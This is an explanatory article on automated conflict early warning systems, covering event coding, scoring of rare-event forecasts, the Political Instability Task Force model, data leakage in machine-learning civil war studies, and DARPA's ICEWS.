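# Automated conflict early warning systems: track record and failure modes

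## What these systems predict and how their forecasts are judged

A conflict early warning system regularly gathers information about countries or regions, estimates where political violence is likely to begin or worsen, and warns people who can respond. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, define a warning as a timely message that lets its recipients prevent a crisis, limit its effects or prepare for it. In the 1970s, the US Department of Defense began to sponsor structured records of political events for forecasting (Schrodt 2015, *Event data in forecasting models*). The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia prompted renewed work in the 1990s. Interest fell after 2001, when Western governments moved money to counter-terrorism, and returned after the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s caught many of them unprepared. The European Union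 launched its system in 2014, and Uppsala University launched VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, in 2017.

Some early warning systems mainly give analysts an organised way to pool their judgement. Automated systems use software for much of the process of turning news reports into risk estimates.

### From a news report to a warning

Researchers at ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) record political violence and protest in every country. A sample entry in the ACLED codebook describes an incident on 16 February 2023, when members of OLF-Shane, an armed group in Ethiopia, stopped a vehicle near the town of Abomsa in Oromia and abducted an unknown number of civilians.

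Someone must first write about an incident, and Schrodt considers this step probably the largest filter in the whole process. Reporters cannot reach many of the most violent areas, editors prefer stories that sell, censors intervene, and coverage tends to increase with wealth. An incident may produce hundreds of texts or none.

A coder then turns the text into a record of who did what to whom, where and when. Under ACLED's rules, the coder classifies the Abomsa incident as violence against civilians, with the subtype abduction, and enters the town's coordinates. Because the abduction took place near Abomsa rather than in it, the location gets a precision code of 2, where 1 is the most precise. The entry mentions no deaths, and ACLED records zero when its sources give no information on them. Software can also do this coding by matching sentences against dictionaries of actors and verbs. It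 can handle far more text than people can, but it makes errors of its own.

Single records are of little use to a statistical model, so the modeller adds them up by place and period. Many systems use a grid of cells half a degree on each side, or roughly 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator (von der Maase, 2025, *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*). Abomsa falls in the cell between 8.5 and 9 degrees north and 39.5 and 40 degrees east, and the abduction adds one to that cell's count of attacks on civilians for February 2023. The modeller uses these counts to calculate predictors such as violence last month, months since the last killing, and violence in neighbouring cells. Death counts are usually converted to ln(deaths + 1), so 0 deaths becomes 0, 19 becomes 3.0 and 199 becomes 5.3. This keeps a few massacres from dominating the fit. Modellers often add slower-changing facts about the country,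 such as its population, economy and type of government.

The model learns from past months how such predictors relate to what happened afterwards. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. A classifier first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given cell and month, and a second model, which learns only from cells and months with deaths, estimates how many. Both steps combine many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the predictors. For the paper's forecasts of July 2024 to June 2025, data were available only up to April 2024. With the same three-month lag, the events of February 2023 could inform forecasts from May onwards.

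Suppose the model gives the Abomsa cell a 12 per cent chance of at least one death in May. Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a probability becomes a warning, and 12 per cent would trigger one if the threshold were 10 per cent but not if it were 15. Sweijs and Teer recommend that an analyst then write a short brief and a credible person take it to the decision-makers, who debate whether to act.

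### Targets and units

Conflict early warning systems differ in what they predict. Some predict onset, which is the start of violence in a place that was at peace. Others predict incidence, which is the presence of violence in a period, whether new or continuing, or escalation, which is a rise in existing violence. Other models forecast the number of deaths, or a change in who rules, such as a coup or a revolution.

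These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. ConflictForecast, which relies heavily on newspaper text, has two "outbreak" targets. The University of Cambridge describes them as a move from no deaths to some deaths, and a move from fewer than 50 deaths in a month to more than 50. A country that had 40 deaths every month and then 60 would meet the second definition, even though its conflict had already begun.

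The unit of a forecast matters as much as its target. A country-year forecast of violence in Ethiopia in 2023 is right if armed groups kill people anywhere in the country at any time that year. A cell-month forecast is right only if the violence occurs in the predicted 55-kilometre square during the predicted month. Mittermaier and colleagues worked with 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East. In an average month of their training data, about fifty of these cells, or fewer than 0.4 per cent, had any deaths from fighting that involved a state. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which forecasts irregular changes of national leader, gives an even lower base rate of 0.17 per cent of country-months, or under 2 per cent of country-years.

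A high score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of skill at another. A system may predict very well which countries will have some violence next year but be no help to an aid agency deciding which district to leave in March.

### The records that serve as yardsticks

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened, and the field relies mostly on two human-coded datasets. ACLED now publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources. It covers protests and riots as well as battles, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The other dataset, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), is stricter. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as a use of armed force by an organised actor that causes at least one direct death, and UCDP counts a conflict as active only in years with at least 25 deaths. Based on the facts in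 ACLED's entry, the abduction near Abomsa would not appear in UCDP.

Such rules can change the recorded start date of a conflict. Högbladh gives the example of fighting between the Ugandan government and the rebel group UNRF II, which caused deaths in 1996, 1997 and 1998 but passed the 25-death threshold only in 1997. A model that forecast an outbreak for 1996 would be right under the one-death rule but a year early under the 25-death threshold.

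UCDP and ACLED both rely largely on reports by others. UCDP's staff first search a global news archive for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre", then check local media, human rights groups' publications and other specialised sources. Högbladh acknowledges that media coverage varies greatly between places and periods. ACLED also uses data from local partner organisations, but warns that death counts are "typically the most biased and least accurate component of conflict reporting". When sources disagree, ACLED uses the lowest figure until a better one is available, and it records "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100. UCDP instead gives low, best and high estimates.

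Mittermaier and colleagues consider the details of recorded events accurate enough for forecasting at the level of map cells. How much violence goes unrecorded is much harder to establish. This affects the scores in an awkward way, because the same records usually supply both the predictors and the outcome. If reporters leave a district, its recorded violence falls, the model forecasts calm, and the next month's record duly shows calm. The forecast then counts as a success. (Reporting bias of this kind is a larger problem still for records that software compiles from news alone.)

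### Precision, recall and the trouble with rare events

Once a threshold has turned probabilities into warnings, every case falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, a warning and then the event), false positives (FP, a false alarm), false negatives (FN, an event without a warning) and true negatives (TN, no warning and no event). The common scores are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of warnings that the event follows.
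- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of events that a warning preceded.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of quiet cases with a false alarm.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

If 100 of 10,000 country-months contain an onset, a model that catches 90 per cent of the onsets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 9,900 quiet months gives 90 true alarms and 990 false ones. It catches most onsets, but its precision is only 8.3 per cent (90 / 1,080) and its F1 is 0.15. With 170 countries, 10,000 country-months is just under five years, so a ministry using this model would receive about eighteen alarms a month, of which one or two would be real.

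Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, does not reveal the problem. This model is right in 90 per cent of months, but a model that never warns of anything is right in 99 per cent.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, where p is the base rate: precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate). The table shows the same model, with 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false positive rate, at different base rates.

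| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | 36 | 996 | 3.5% |
| 0.17% | 15 | 998 | 1.5% |

The last two rows use the approximate base rates for deaths in a map cell and for irregular leadership changes in a country-month. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the model would need to cut its false positive rate from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, with recall unchanged, to reach a precision of even 50 per cent.

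Even with a precision of 8.3 per cent, a country on the model's list is eight times as likely to see an onset as a country picked at random. That is a good reason to ask an analyst to read about the country, but not to evacuate an embassy. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2024) takes a similar view of the field in general, holding that precise warnings of an imminent outbreak are rarely possible but that data can help to assess levels of risk. As false alarms accumulate, however, they use up money and staff time, and people who receive too many of them stop reading.

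AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When events are rare, AUC makes a model look better than it is. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, point out that the false positive rate stays very low because nearly every case is a true negative. Drawing the curve for the model above with straight lines from its single known point to the corners gives an area of 0.90, even though eleven in twelve of its alarms were false. Cranmer and Desmarais prefer the area under a curve of precision against recall, which leaves out the true negatives.

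The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The score penalises false confidence, but when events are rare, the scores of good and bad forecasts fall within a very narrow range. With a base rate of 1 per cent, forecasting 1 per cent for every country-month scores 0.0099. Using the model above, and sensibly assigning 8.3 per cent to the flagged months and 0.1 per cent to the rest, scores 0.0092. Mittermaier and colleagues found the same effect with scores for whole distributions of possible death counts. Their models beat the benchmarks by margins that looked trivial, but a simulation showed that the margins probably reflected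 sizeable differences in quality.

The choice of test period affects all of these figures. For instance, Von der Maase trained on data up to the end of 2015 and scored the forecasts on 2016 to 2018. This is fair as long as there is no data leakage, meaning that no information about the test months reaches the model in training. A true-future test, in which forecasters publish their forecasts before the outcomes exist, removes most doubts about leakage, but the forecasts can't be fully scored until the period they cover has passed.

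### Simple rivals, and why old wars are easy to forecast

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how a trivial method would score. A method that always warns has perfect recall, and its precision equals the base rate. In the example above, its precision would be 1 per cent and its F1 0.02, so the model's F1 of 0.15 is clearly better.

The other simple baseline, persistence, forecasts that next month will be like this month, and it is much harder to beat. Suppose a country has ten years of monthly data, with a single five-year war in the middle. Assuming the month before the data begins was peaceful, persistence is wrong in the first month of the war and the first month of the peace that follows, and right in the other 118 months. Its precision and recall for months of war are both 98 per cent. But its recall for onsets is always zero, because an onset is by definition a month of violence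 after a month of peace. Real systems are also compared with persistence, and Mittermaier and colleagues note that forecasts of a single number often struggle to beat simple rules. The VIEWS prediction competitions later compared complex models with a more refined baseline, Conflictology, which also uses only recent history.

Persistence does so well because wars tend to continue. Fighting spreads weapons, weakens the state, destroys roads and trade, and creates people who profit from more of it. These effects make further fighting likelier in the same place and nearby, which researchers call a "conflict trap". Von der Maase adds that last month's deaths indirectly reflect many causes for which nobody has monthly local data, such as ethnic tension or a breakdown of local authority. Past violence is by far the strongest predictor in current models. In their VIEWS forecasts for 2020 to 2022,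 Hegre and colleagues (2020) predicted near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which few specialists would have needed a model to foresee.

Recent violence is the best predictor of conflict, so systems have less to go on where there has been none. Most of the other predictors, such as income, terrain and political institutions, barely change from one month to the next, so they may show that a country is fragile but not that it will break down in a particular month. There are also few conflict onsets to learn from, and countries in very similar situations often end up differently. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at telling when violence will erupt. Similarly, *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a European Commission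 workshop held in March 2025, reports that machine learning works best where there is already instability and struggles to predict new conflicts in previously peaceful societies.

The way modellers train their systems makes this worse. Suppose a quiet district has a 1 per cent chance of an outbreak that would kill 100 people. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is one death, and the one that minimises the expected absolute error is zero. Each is the best forecast by its own measure, but neither looks like a warning. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) finds that a general model that minimises error is unlikely to predict an onset, and suggests scoring quiet zones separately, with a large reward for each onset caught. Forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, which *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (2025) asked for, can also show the 1 per cent chance.

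### How current systems differ

*A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) compares systems on their openness, key parameters and forecasts, and finds that the parameters vary considerably. Uppsala University's VIEWS issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an index that looks four years ahead and relies on 22 slow-moving risk factors. ConflictForecast offers several horizons and updates every month (*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*). A tool from the World Resources Institute's Water, Peace & Security Partnership concentrates on water-related risks. Sweijs and Teer list eleven systems in an annex to their report, including the Political Instability Monitor of The Hague Centre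 for Strategic Studies.

| System | Target | Horizon | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Violent conflict, including its death toll | Up to 36 months | Countries worldwide; map cells in Africa and the Middle East |
| Global Conflict Risk Index | Probability of conflict multiplied by its likely intensity | Four years | 140 countries |
| ConflictForecast | Outbreak of any violence, or of more than 50 deaths a month | Several | Worldwide, for several geographical units |
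| Political Instability Monitor (as of 2022) | Conflict within a state with at least 25 deaths a year | 1, 6 and 12 months | Countries and their largest subdivisions, worldwide |
| Water, Peace and Security tool | Conflict | 12 months | Africa, the Middle East, South and Southeast Asia |

One cannot rank these systems by their published scores because the systems are designed to answer different questions. The EU uses the index in its early warning system to pick out countries for closer study by its own experts, and does not regard prediction as the system's purpose.

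Despite these differences, Rød and colleagues found that the systems overlap considerably in the countries they place at highest risk. This overlap is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because many of the systems are trained on the same records of past violence, and a country with a long war will rank near the top of almost any list that gives weight to history. Agreement about the level of risk in countries at peace would be stronger evidence.

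Rød and colleagues also call for more open data and code. VIEWS and ConflictForecast publish their forecasts, so anyone can later check them against what happened. Sweijs and Teer, who wrote their report with British government funding, advise keeping an official system closed because armed groups or governments might otherwise act on its warnings. That concern is reasonable, but nobody outside a ministry can count its false alarms if it keeps its forecasts secret.

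## The Political Instability Task Force and later civil war models

Some forecasting models use no news reports and rely instead on facts about a country that change slowly, such as its type of government or its infant mortality. The best known come from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of university scholars that began advising the US government in 1994 on which states were vulnerable to failure. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded the group. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, count the group's creation among the main events in the field's revival. George Mason University housed the group's data and analysis until 2012, according to the university's *Political Instability Task Force* page.

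Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the task force's global model in January 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The model forecasts the start of instability two years ahead, and the paper reports an accuracy of over 80 per cent.

### What the model forecasts, and from what

"Instability" here covers several kinds of event. Civil wars count if state forces take part and the fighting kills at least 1,000 people in all and at least 100 a year. Genocides also count, as do "politicides", in which a state sets out to destroy a political group. The third kind is adverse regime change. This is usually a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy, measured as a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale of how democratic a country is. State collapse (Somalia in the early 1990s) and radical revolution (Iran in 1979) also count, but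 a peaceful transition to democracy does not.

These events often occur together, so Goldstone and colleagues merged any that overlapped or fell within five years of each other in the same country. This left 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, about half of which combined several kinds of event. Readers therefore can't tell from the model's warning whether to expect a bloodless coup or a massacre.

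The researchers tried many predictors and kept four. The table gives each predictor's odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of an onset when the other three stay the same.

| Predictor | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial autocracy against full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism against full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2–18 |
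| | Partial democracy with factionalism against full autocracy | 37 | 14–101 |
| | Full democracy against full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile against one at the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9–15 |
| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more neighbours in conflict against fewer | 22 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination | Present against absent | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

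If a full autocracy has a 0.5 per cent chance of an onset, its odds are 1 to 199. With an odds ratio of 37, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have odds of 37 to 199, or a chance of about 16 per cent.

Regime type is by far the strongest predictor of the four. Goldstone and colleagues defined its five categories using Polity data on how a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can compete for political influence. A partial democracy holds competitive elections, but either its elections or its political participation is not fully democratic. "Factionalism" means polarised blocs compete for narrow interests and refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup.

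The political scientist James Vreeland objected that this reasoning is partly circular. Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, when deciding whether a country is factional, so the predictor may already include a little of the outcome. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The odds ratio for factionalism hardly changed, whereas it should have dropped sharply if factionalism had merely stood in for unrest. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on how well the added measures capture the violence the coders had in mind.

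The neighbourhood predictor is crude because it can only be positive for countries with at least four neighbours. In 2003, only 77 of the 160 countries with more than 500,000 people had that many, so more than half could not meet the threshold.

### How the researchers reached 80 per cent

Onsets followed only 1.9 per cent of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the data. Goldstone and colleagues therefore used medicine's case-control design, which compares everyone who has a rare disease with a sample of similar people who do not.

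The Task Force matched each onset of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year. For an African country where instability began in 1969, it drew three African countries at random from those stable from at least 1965 to 1971, then compared all four as they were in 1967. It could use 117 of the onsets, which gave 351 controls. The matching removes differences between regions and decades, so the model's predictions do not simply reflect Africa being less stable than western Europe.

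The fitted model gives each country-year a score. To turn scores into forecasts, the researchers set a threshold at which the error rates for onsets and controls were about equal. At that threshold, the model correctly classified 80 per cent of the onsets and 82 per cent of the controls.

In this sample, however, one case in four is an onset, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the real world. The 80 per cent figure is a fair measure of how well the four predictors separate the two groups, but a poor guide to how often a warning will be correct.

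### The same model applied to every country

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a test much closer to real use. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to rank every country not already in conflict for each year from 1995 to 2004. They re-estimated the model for each year's forecast using only earlier data, and treated a place in the top fifth of the ranking as a warning.

The paper prints the counts from this test, and they allow a direct comparison with the matched sample.

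| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 117 of 468 | 21 of 1,246 |
| Base rate | 25% | 1.7% |
| Recall | 80% | 86% |
| Quiet cases classified correctly | 82% | 81% |
| True alarms | 94 | 18 |
| False alarms | 64 | 233 |
| Precision | 59% | 7% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The model separated stable from unstable countries as well as before, but its precision fell from 59 to 7 per cent purely because onsets are much rarer outside the matched sample. The analyst's list would have held about 25 countries each year, and on average fewer than two of them would have become unstable in the year forecast. Among country-years in the top tenth of scores, 87 per cent led to an onset in the matched sample, compared with 11 per cent (14 of about 125) in the test on all countries.

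A list like this can still be useful. It caught 18 of the 21 onsets, and there were none at all in the two lowest fifths of the ranking, which cover about 500 country-years. A ministry with few analysts could safely have given those countries less attention. Some of the false alarms were probably also early rather than wrong. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. (They drew this estimate from the matched samples, which contain far more unstable countries than the world does, so it may be too high.)

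The test was also not fully out of sample. The imaginary analyst was working in 1994, but the researchers had chosen the model's four predictors and five regime categories using data up to 2003, so most of the onsets in the test had already helped to shape the model. The exceptions were four onsets that the task force added to its list later. The model put three of these in the top fifth and missed the other, Thailand in 2004. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to be strong evidence.

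The model cannot predict when a crisis will begin. Its accuracy was 75 per cent with data from four years before the onset and only slightly above its usual level with data from one year before, so the predictors barely indicate how close a crisis is. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy (2012), in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, regard a two-year forecast as valuable for longer-term planning but inadequate for responding to a crisis. They therefore added event data to country statistics to forecast crises in 25 countries over half-month periods. Their model's accuracy usually exceeded 90 per cent, but crises occurred in only about 6 per cent of the periods, so a model that never predicted a crisis would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. They considered precision and recall too low and too inconsistent for practical use.

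### Drift

A model fitted to past data relies on its predictors keeping the same relationship with the outcome. Drift occurs when that relationship changes and the model becomes less accurate as a result, even if the data are perfect and the model was built correctly.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, compared the predictive power of the task force's model across different periods and found that it varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, which was also the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test on all countries, and was relatively poor in the years that followed. The result Goldstone and colleagues published was therefore accurate, but it came from the period when the model performed best.

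Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type. The researchers also found similar problems in two other models, one of non-violent uprisings, which Chenoweth had helped to build, and one of armed conflict. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and warn against treating a successful forecast as proof of the theory behind it.

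Chance may explain some of the variation. With 21 onsets, a recall of 86 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 65 to 95 per cent, so a model of constant quality could do well in one decade and noticeably worse in the next. Chance is less likely to be the whole explanation because the two other models had similar results.

Regular re-estimation is the usual remedy, and Goldstone and colleagues included it in their test, but it works slowly when events are rare. At two new onsets a year, five years of new evidence would add 10 cases to the original 117. Older cases would still outnumber new ones by more than ten to one, so the model would be slow to reflect a change such as autocracies becoming more fragile. Dropping the older cases would leave very little data to estimate the model from.

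### The claim that machine learning does much better

Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complicated model, but the neural networks they tried did no better than a simple regression. Six years later, however, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) reported a large gain from machine learning in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*.

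Civil war models usually used logistic regression, in which the estimated risk either rises or falls steadily as a predictor increases. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can also represent risk that is high only within a narrow range of a predictor or only when two conditions hold together. Muchlinski and colleagues wrote that the standard models missed most civil war onsets in new data. On a test set of 896 country-years after 2000, with 19 onsets, they reported an AUC of 0.94 for their random forest. Logistic regressions using the predictors from three well-known earlier studies scored 0.69, 0.83 and 0.90.

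Two critiques followed in the same journal. One, by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, concerned cross-validation, in which a researcher splits the data into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the researcher uses the same splits to choose the model's settings and to report its score, the score will be too high, because the chosen settings are partly those that happened to suit the test cases. Wang (2018), in a comment under the same title as the original paper, avoided this by choosing the settings in a separate inner round of cross-validation. Wang reported 0.92 for the random forest and at most 0.80 for logistic regression, so the advantage of machine learning seemed to survive. Muchlinski and colleagues replied in 2019 with clarifications and revised code.

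All of them had missed a more serious error. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) searched for studies from 2016 to 2021 that predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. Twelve of these studies had published their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, all involving data leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

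### How filling in missing values gave away the answer

Country data are full of gaps, and many models cannot run with gaps, so researchers fill them with estimates. This is called imputation. In the test set that Muchlinski and colleagues used, more than 95 per cent of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. The leak, as Kapoor and Narayanan reconstruct it, worked like this:

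1. The researchers put the training and test data together and ran a single imputation program on both.
2. The program estimated each missing value from the other columns, and one of those columns was the outcome, war or peace. It could see this column for the test cases too.
3. In the training data, the program learned what values tend to go with peace and with war. One important predictor was agricultural exports as a share of the economy. Among the real figures, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily. Among the figures that the program filled in, they did not overlap at all.
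4. The program then filled the gaps in the test data in the same way. A test case labelled "peace" received a value typical of peace.
5. The random forest had learned from the training data that values in this narrow range meant peace. When it met the same range in the test data, it forecast peace and was right, because the program had used the correct answer to produce the value.

Suppose the program's estimates of missing export figures all lie close to 5 per cent for peaceful countries. A country with no export figure for 2005 and no war that year gets an estimate of about 5 per cent, and the random forest uses that value to classify the country as peaceful. Nobody could fill in the figure this way in a real forecast for next year, because the outcome would not yet be known.

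The leak also explains why the random forest gained so much more than the other models. A decision tree can isolate values between 4.9 and 5.1, while a logistic regression has one coefficient for each predictor, so it can only represent risk as rising or falling as the value increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with a simulation. They generated 1,000 cases with an onset and 1,000 without, and gave each a single predictor, a random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 for the onsets and 0 for the rest. The two curves overlap so much that no valid method can classify more than about 69 per cent of such cases correctly. They then deleted some of the values, imputed the training and test data together, and tested a random forest. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, when it should have fallen. With 95 per cent of the values gone, a valid method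 would classify about 51 per cent of cases correctly, barely better than chance.

### Scores before and after correction

The fix for this leak is to keep the test cases, especially their outcomes, out of the program that fills in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the four studies with this and other corrections. Two of them, by Wang and by Colaresi and Mahmood, had the same leak because they reused the data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. The fourth, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, had a different leak. Several of its predictors were other measures of the outcome, such as whether other researchers' datasets recorded a civil war in that country and year.

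| Study | Measure | Best complex model, reported → corrected | Best logistic regression, reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models lose their large advantage in every case. The first row deserves the least weight because 95 per cent of the values in its test set are missing, which makes it a poor test of any model. Kapoor and Narayanan do not defend its use. The data behind Wang's comment are much better, with about 17 per cent of values missing and 116 onsets, and on those data the best complex model leads by 0.01.

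Even that small lead depends on how researchers split the data. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the years, so a model may train on data from 1995 and then predict 1985. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, the best logistic regression scored 0.80 and the best complex model 0.77. The logistic regressions used predictors from studies that were already more than ten years old.

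The study by Kaufman and colleagues also shows how much better a model can look when it is compared with a weak baseline. They predicted whether a civil war was going on in a given year and compared their models with a rule that always forecasts peace, which is right 86 per cent of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5 per cent of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

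These results concern yearly country data with few onsets, where a flexible method has little to learn from and many ways to go wrong, so they do not show that machine learning is useless for forecasting conflict. They suggest that an AUC of around 0.8 is realistic in this setting. A much higher figure for civil war onsets from the same kind of data is a reason to check for leakage first. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. They had to examine the code, and three of the fifteen studies that otherwise met their criteria had not shared complete code and data.

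Corrections of this kind spread slowly. In 2024, Murphy and colleagues still listed the 2016 random forests among the methods that had improved prediction, without mentioning the data leakage.

### Do theories of war improve forecasts?

Researchers also disagree about how to choose predictors. Blair and Sambanis argued in 2020 that a model does better if its predictors come from a theory of how civil wars begin. Their "escalation" model used such predictors to forecast onsets one and six months ahead. They reported that its one-month forecasts had an AUC of 0.85 and that it beat several alternatives. It beat one of these, the CAMEO model, named after a standard list of event types, by 0.03.

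Beger, Morgan and Ward replied in 2021 that the result came from an unusual way of calculating the AUC. Researchers normally draw the curve behind the AUC directly from the model's ranking of cases. When there are few onsets, the curve has visible steps, one for each onset. Blair and Sambanis had used a smoothed curve, which assumes that the scores of war cases and peace cases each follow a bell curve. The area under that curve then depends on the shape of the fitted bell curves as well as on where the model ranked the onsets. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, using the ordinary curve completely changes the original results. Blair and Sambanis defended their approach in a 2021 rebuttal.

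The choice of curve matters this much because the test data contained only 11 onsets among 15,744 cases, so each onset carries one eleventh of the weight in the ordinary AUC. Moving one onset from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.09, three times the gap between the escalation model and the CAMEO model.

Kapoor and Narayanan put a 95 per cent confidence interval around each of the smoothed scores.

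| Model | One month ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation (theory-guided) | 0.66–0.95 | 0.64–0.93 |
| CAMEO | 0.65–0.95 | 0.58–0.92 |
| Goldstein | 0.62–0.93 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Quad | 0.63–0.95 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Average | 0.65–0.95 | 0.60–0.92 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and none of the differences between the escalation model and its rivals was statistically significant, even with the smoothing that favoured it. The data do not show that theory helped, but they don't rule it out either, since a real advantage of a few hundredths would be undetectable with so few onsets. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many onsets, or 44. This study left out the uncertainty, which is common. Nine of the twelve studies that Kapoor and Narayanan examined gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests when they compared models.

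In *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) always train on earlier periods and test on later ones. They repeat this over several periods so that the score does not depend on one stretch of years with hardly any onsets. They also replace some of the slow country statistics with monthly counts of arrests, censorship, declarations of martial law and similar events, which software extracts from news articles in 64 countries. They report that these counts improve forecasts of conflict onset. Fresher data could plausibly help more than a better algorithm or theory, because a yearly infant mortality figure cannot reflect a wave of arrests last month.

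## ICEWS: the US military's system and the forecasting of changes of government

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US armed forces, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to put fresh news data into conflict forecasts. *Exploring the Past, Anticipating the Future* (Schneider, Gleditsch and Carey, 2010) describes the system's purpose as telling commanders which countries were likely to face a crisis, what was driving it, and which mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures might calm it.

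Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, puts the funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls ICEWS the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, the investment was probably about as much as the US National Science Foundation spent on all research in international relations and comparative politics over the same years.

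### How ICEWS turned news into forecasts

The first phase used 8 million news stories from 25 sources. Software coded only the first four sentences of each story and produced 3 million event records, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier project. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, report that in informal checks more than 70 per cent of the software's records were correct, compared with 50 per cent for older programs. Human coders get about 80 per cent right at best.

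ICEWS forecast five "events of interest", which Schrodt lists with their definitions.

| Event of interest | Definition |
|---|---|
| Domestic political crisis | Significant opposition to the government, short of rebellion or insurgency, such as a power struggle with disruptive strikes or violent clashes |
| Rebellion | Organised opposition that seeks autonomy or independence |
| Insurgency | Organised opposition that seeks to overthrow the central government |
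| Ethnic or religious violence | Violence between such groups that is not aimed specifically at the government |
| International crisis | Conflict between states, or tension that could lead to it |

At first the system covered 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, from Madagascar to Japan. Together they held about half the world's population.

ICEWS used several models to forecast each event, including statistical ones built by a team at Duke University under the political scientist Michael Ward. The team's rebellion model used the number of hostile statements between government and opposition three months earlier, and let their effect vary with the number of ethnic groups the state excluded from power. Hostile statements raised the estimated risk most where one or two groups were excluded, and made almost no difference where none were.

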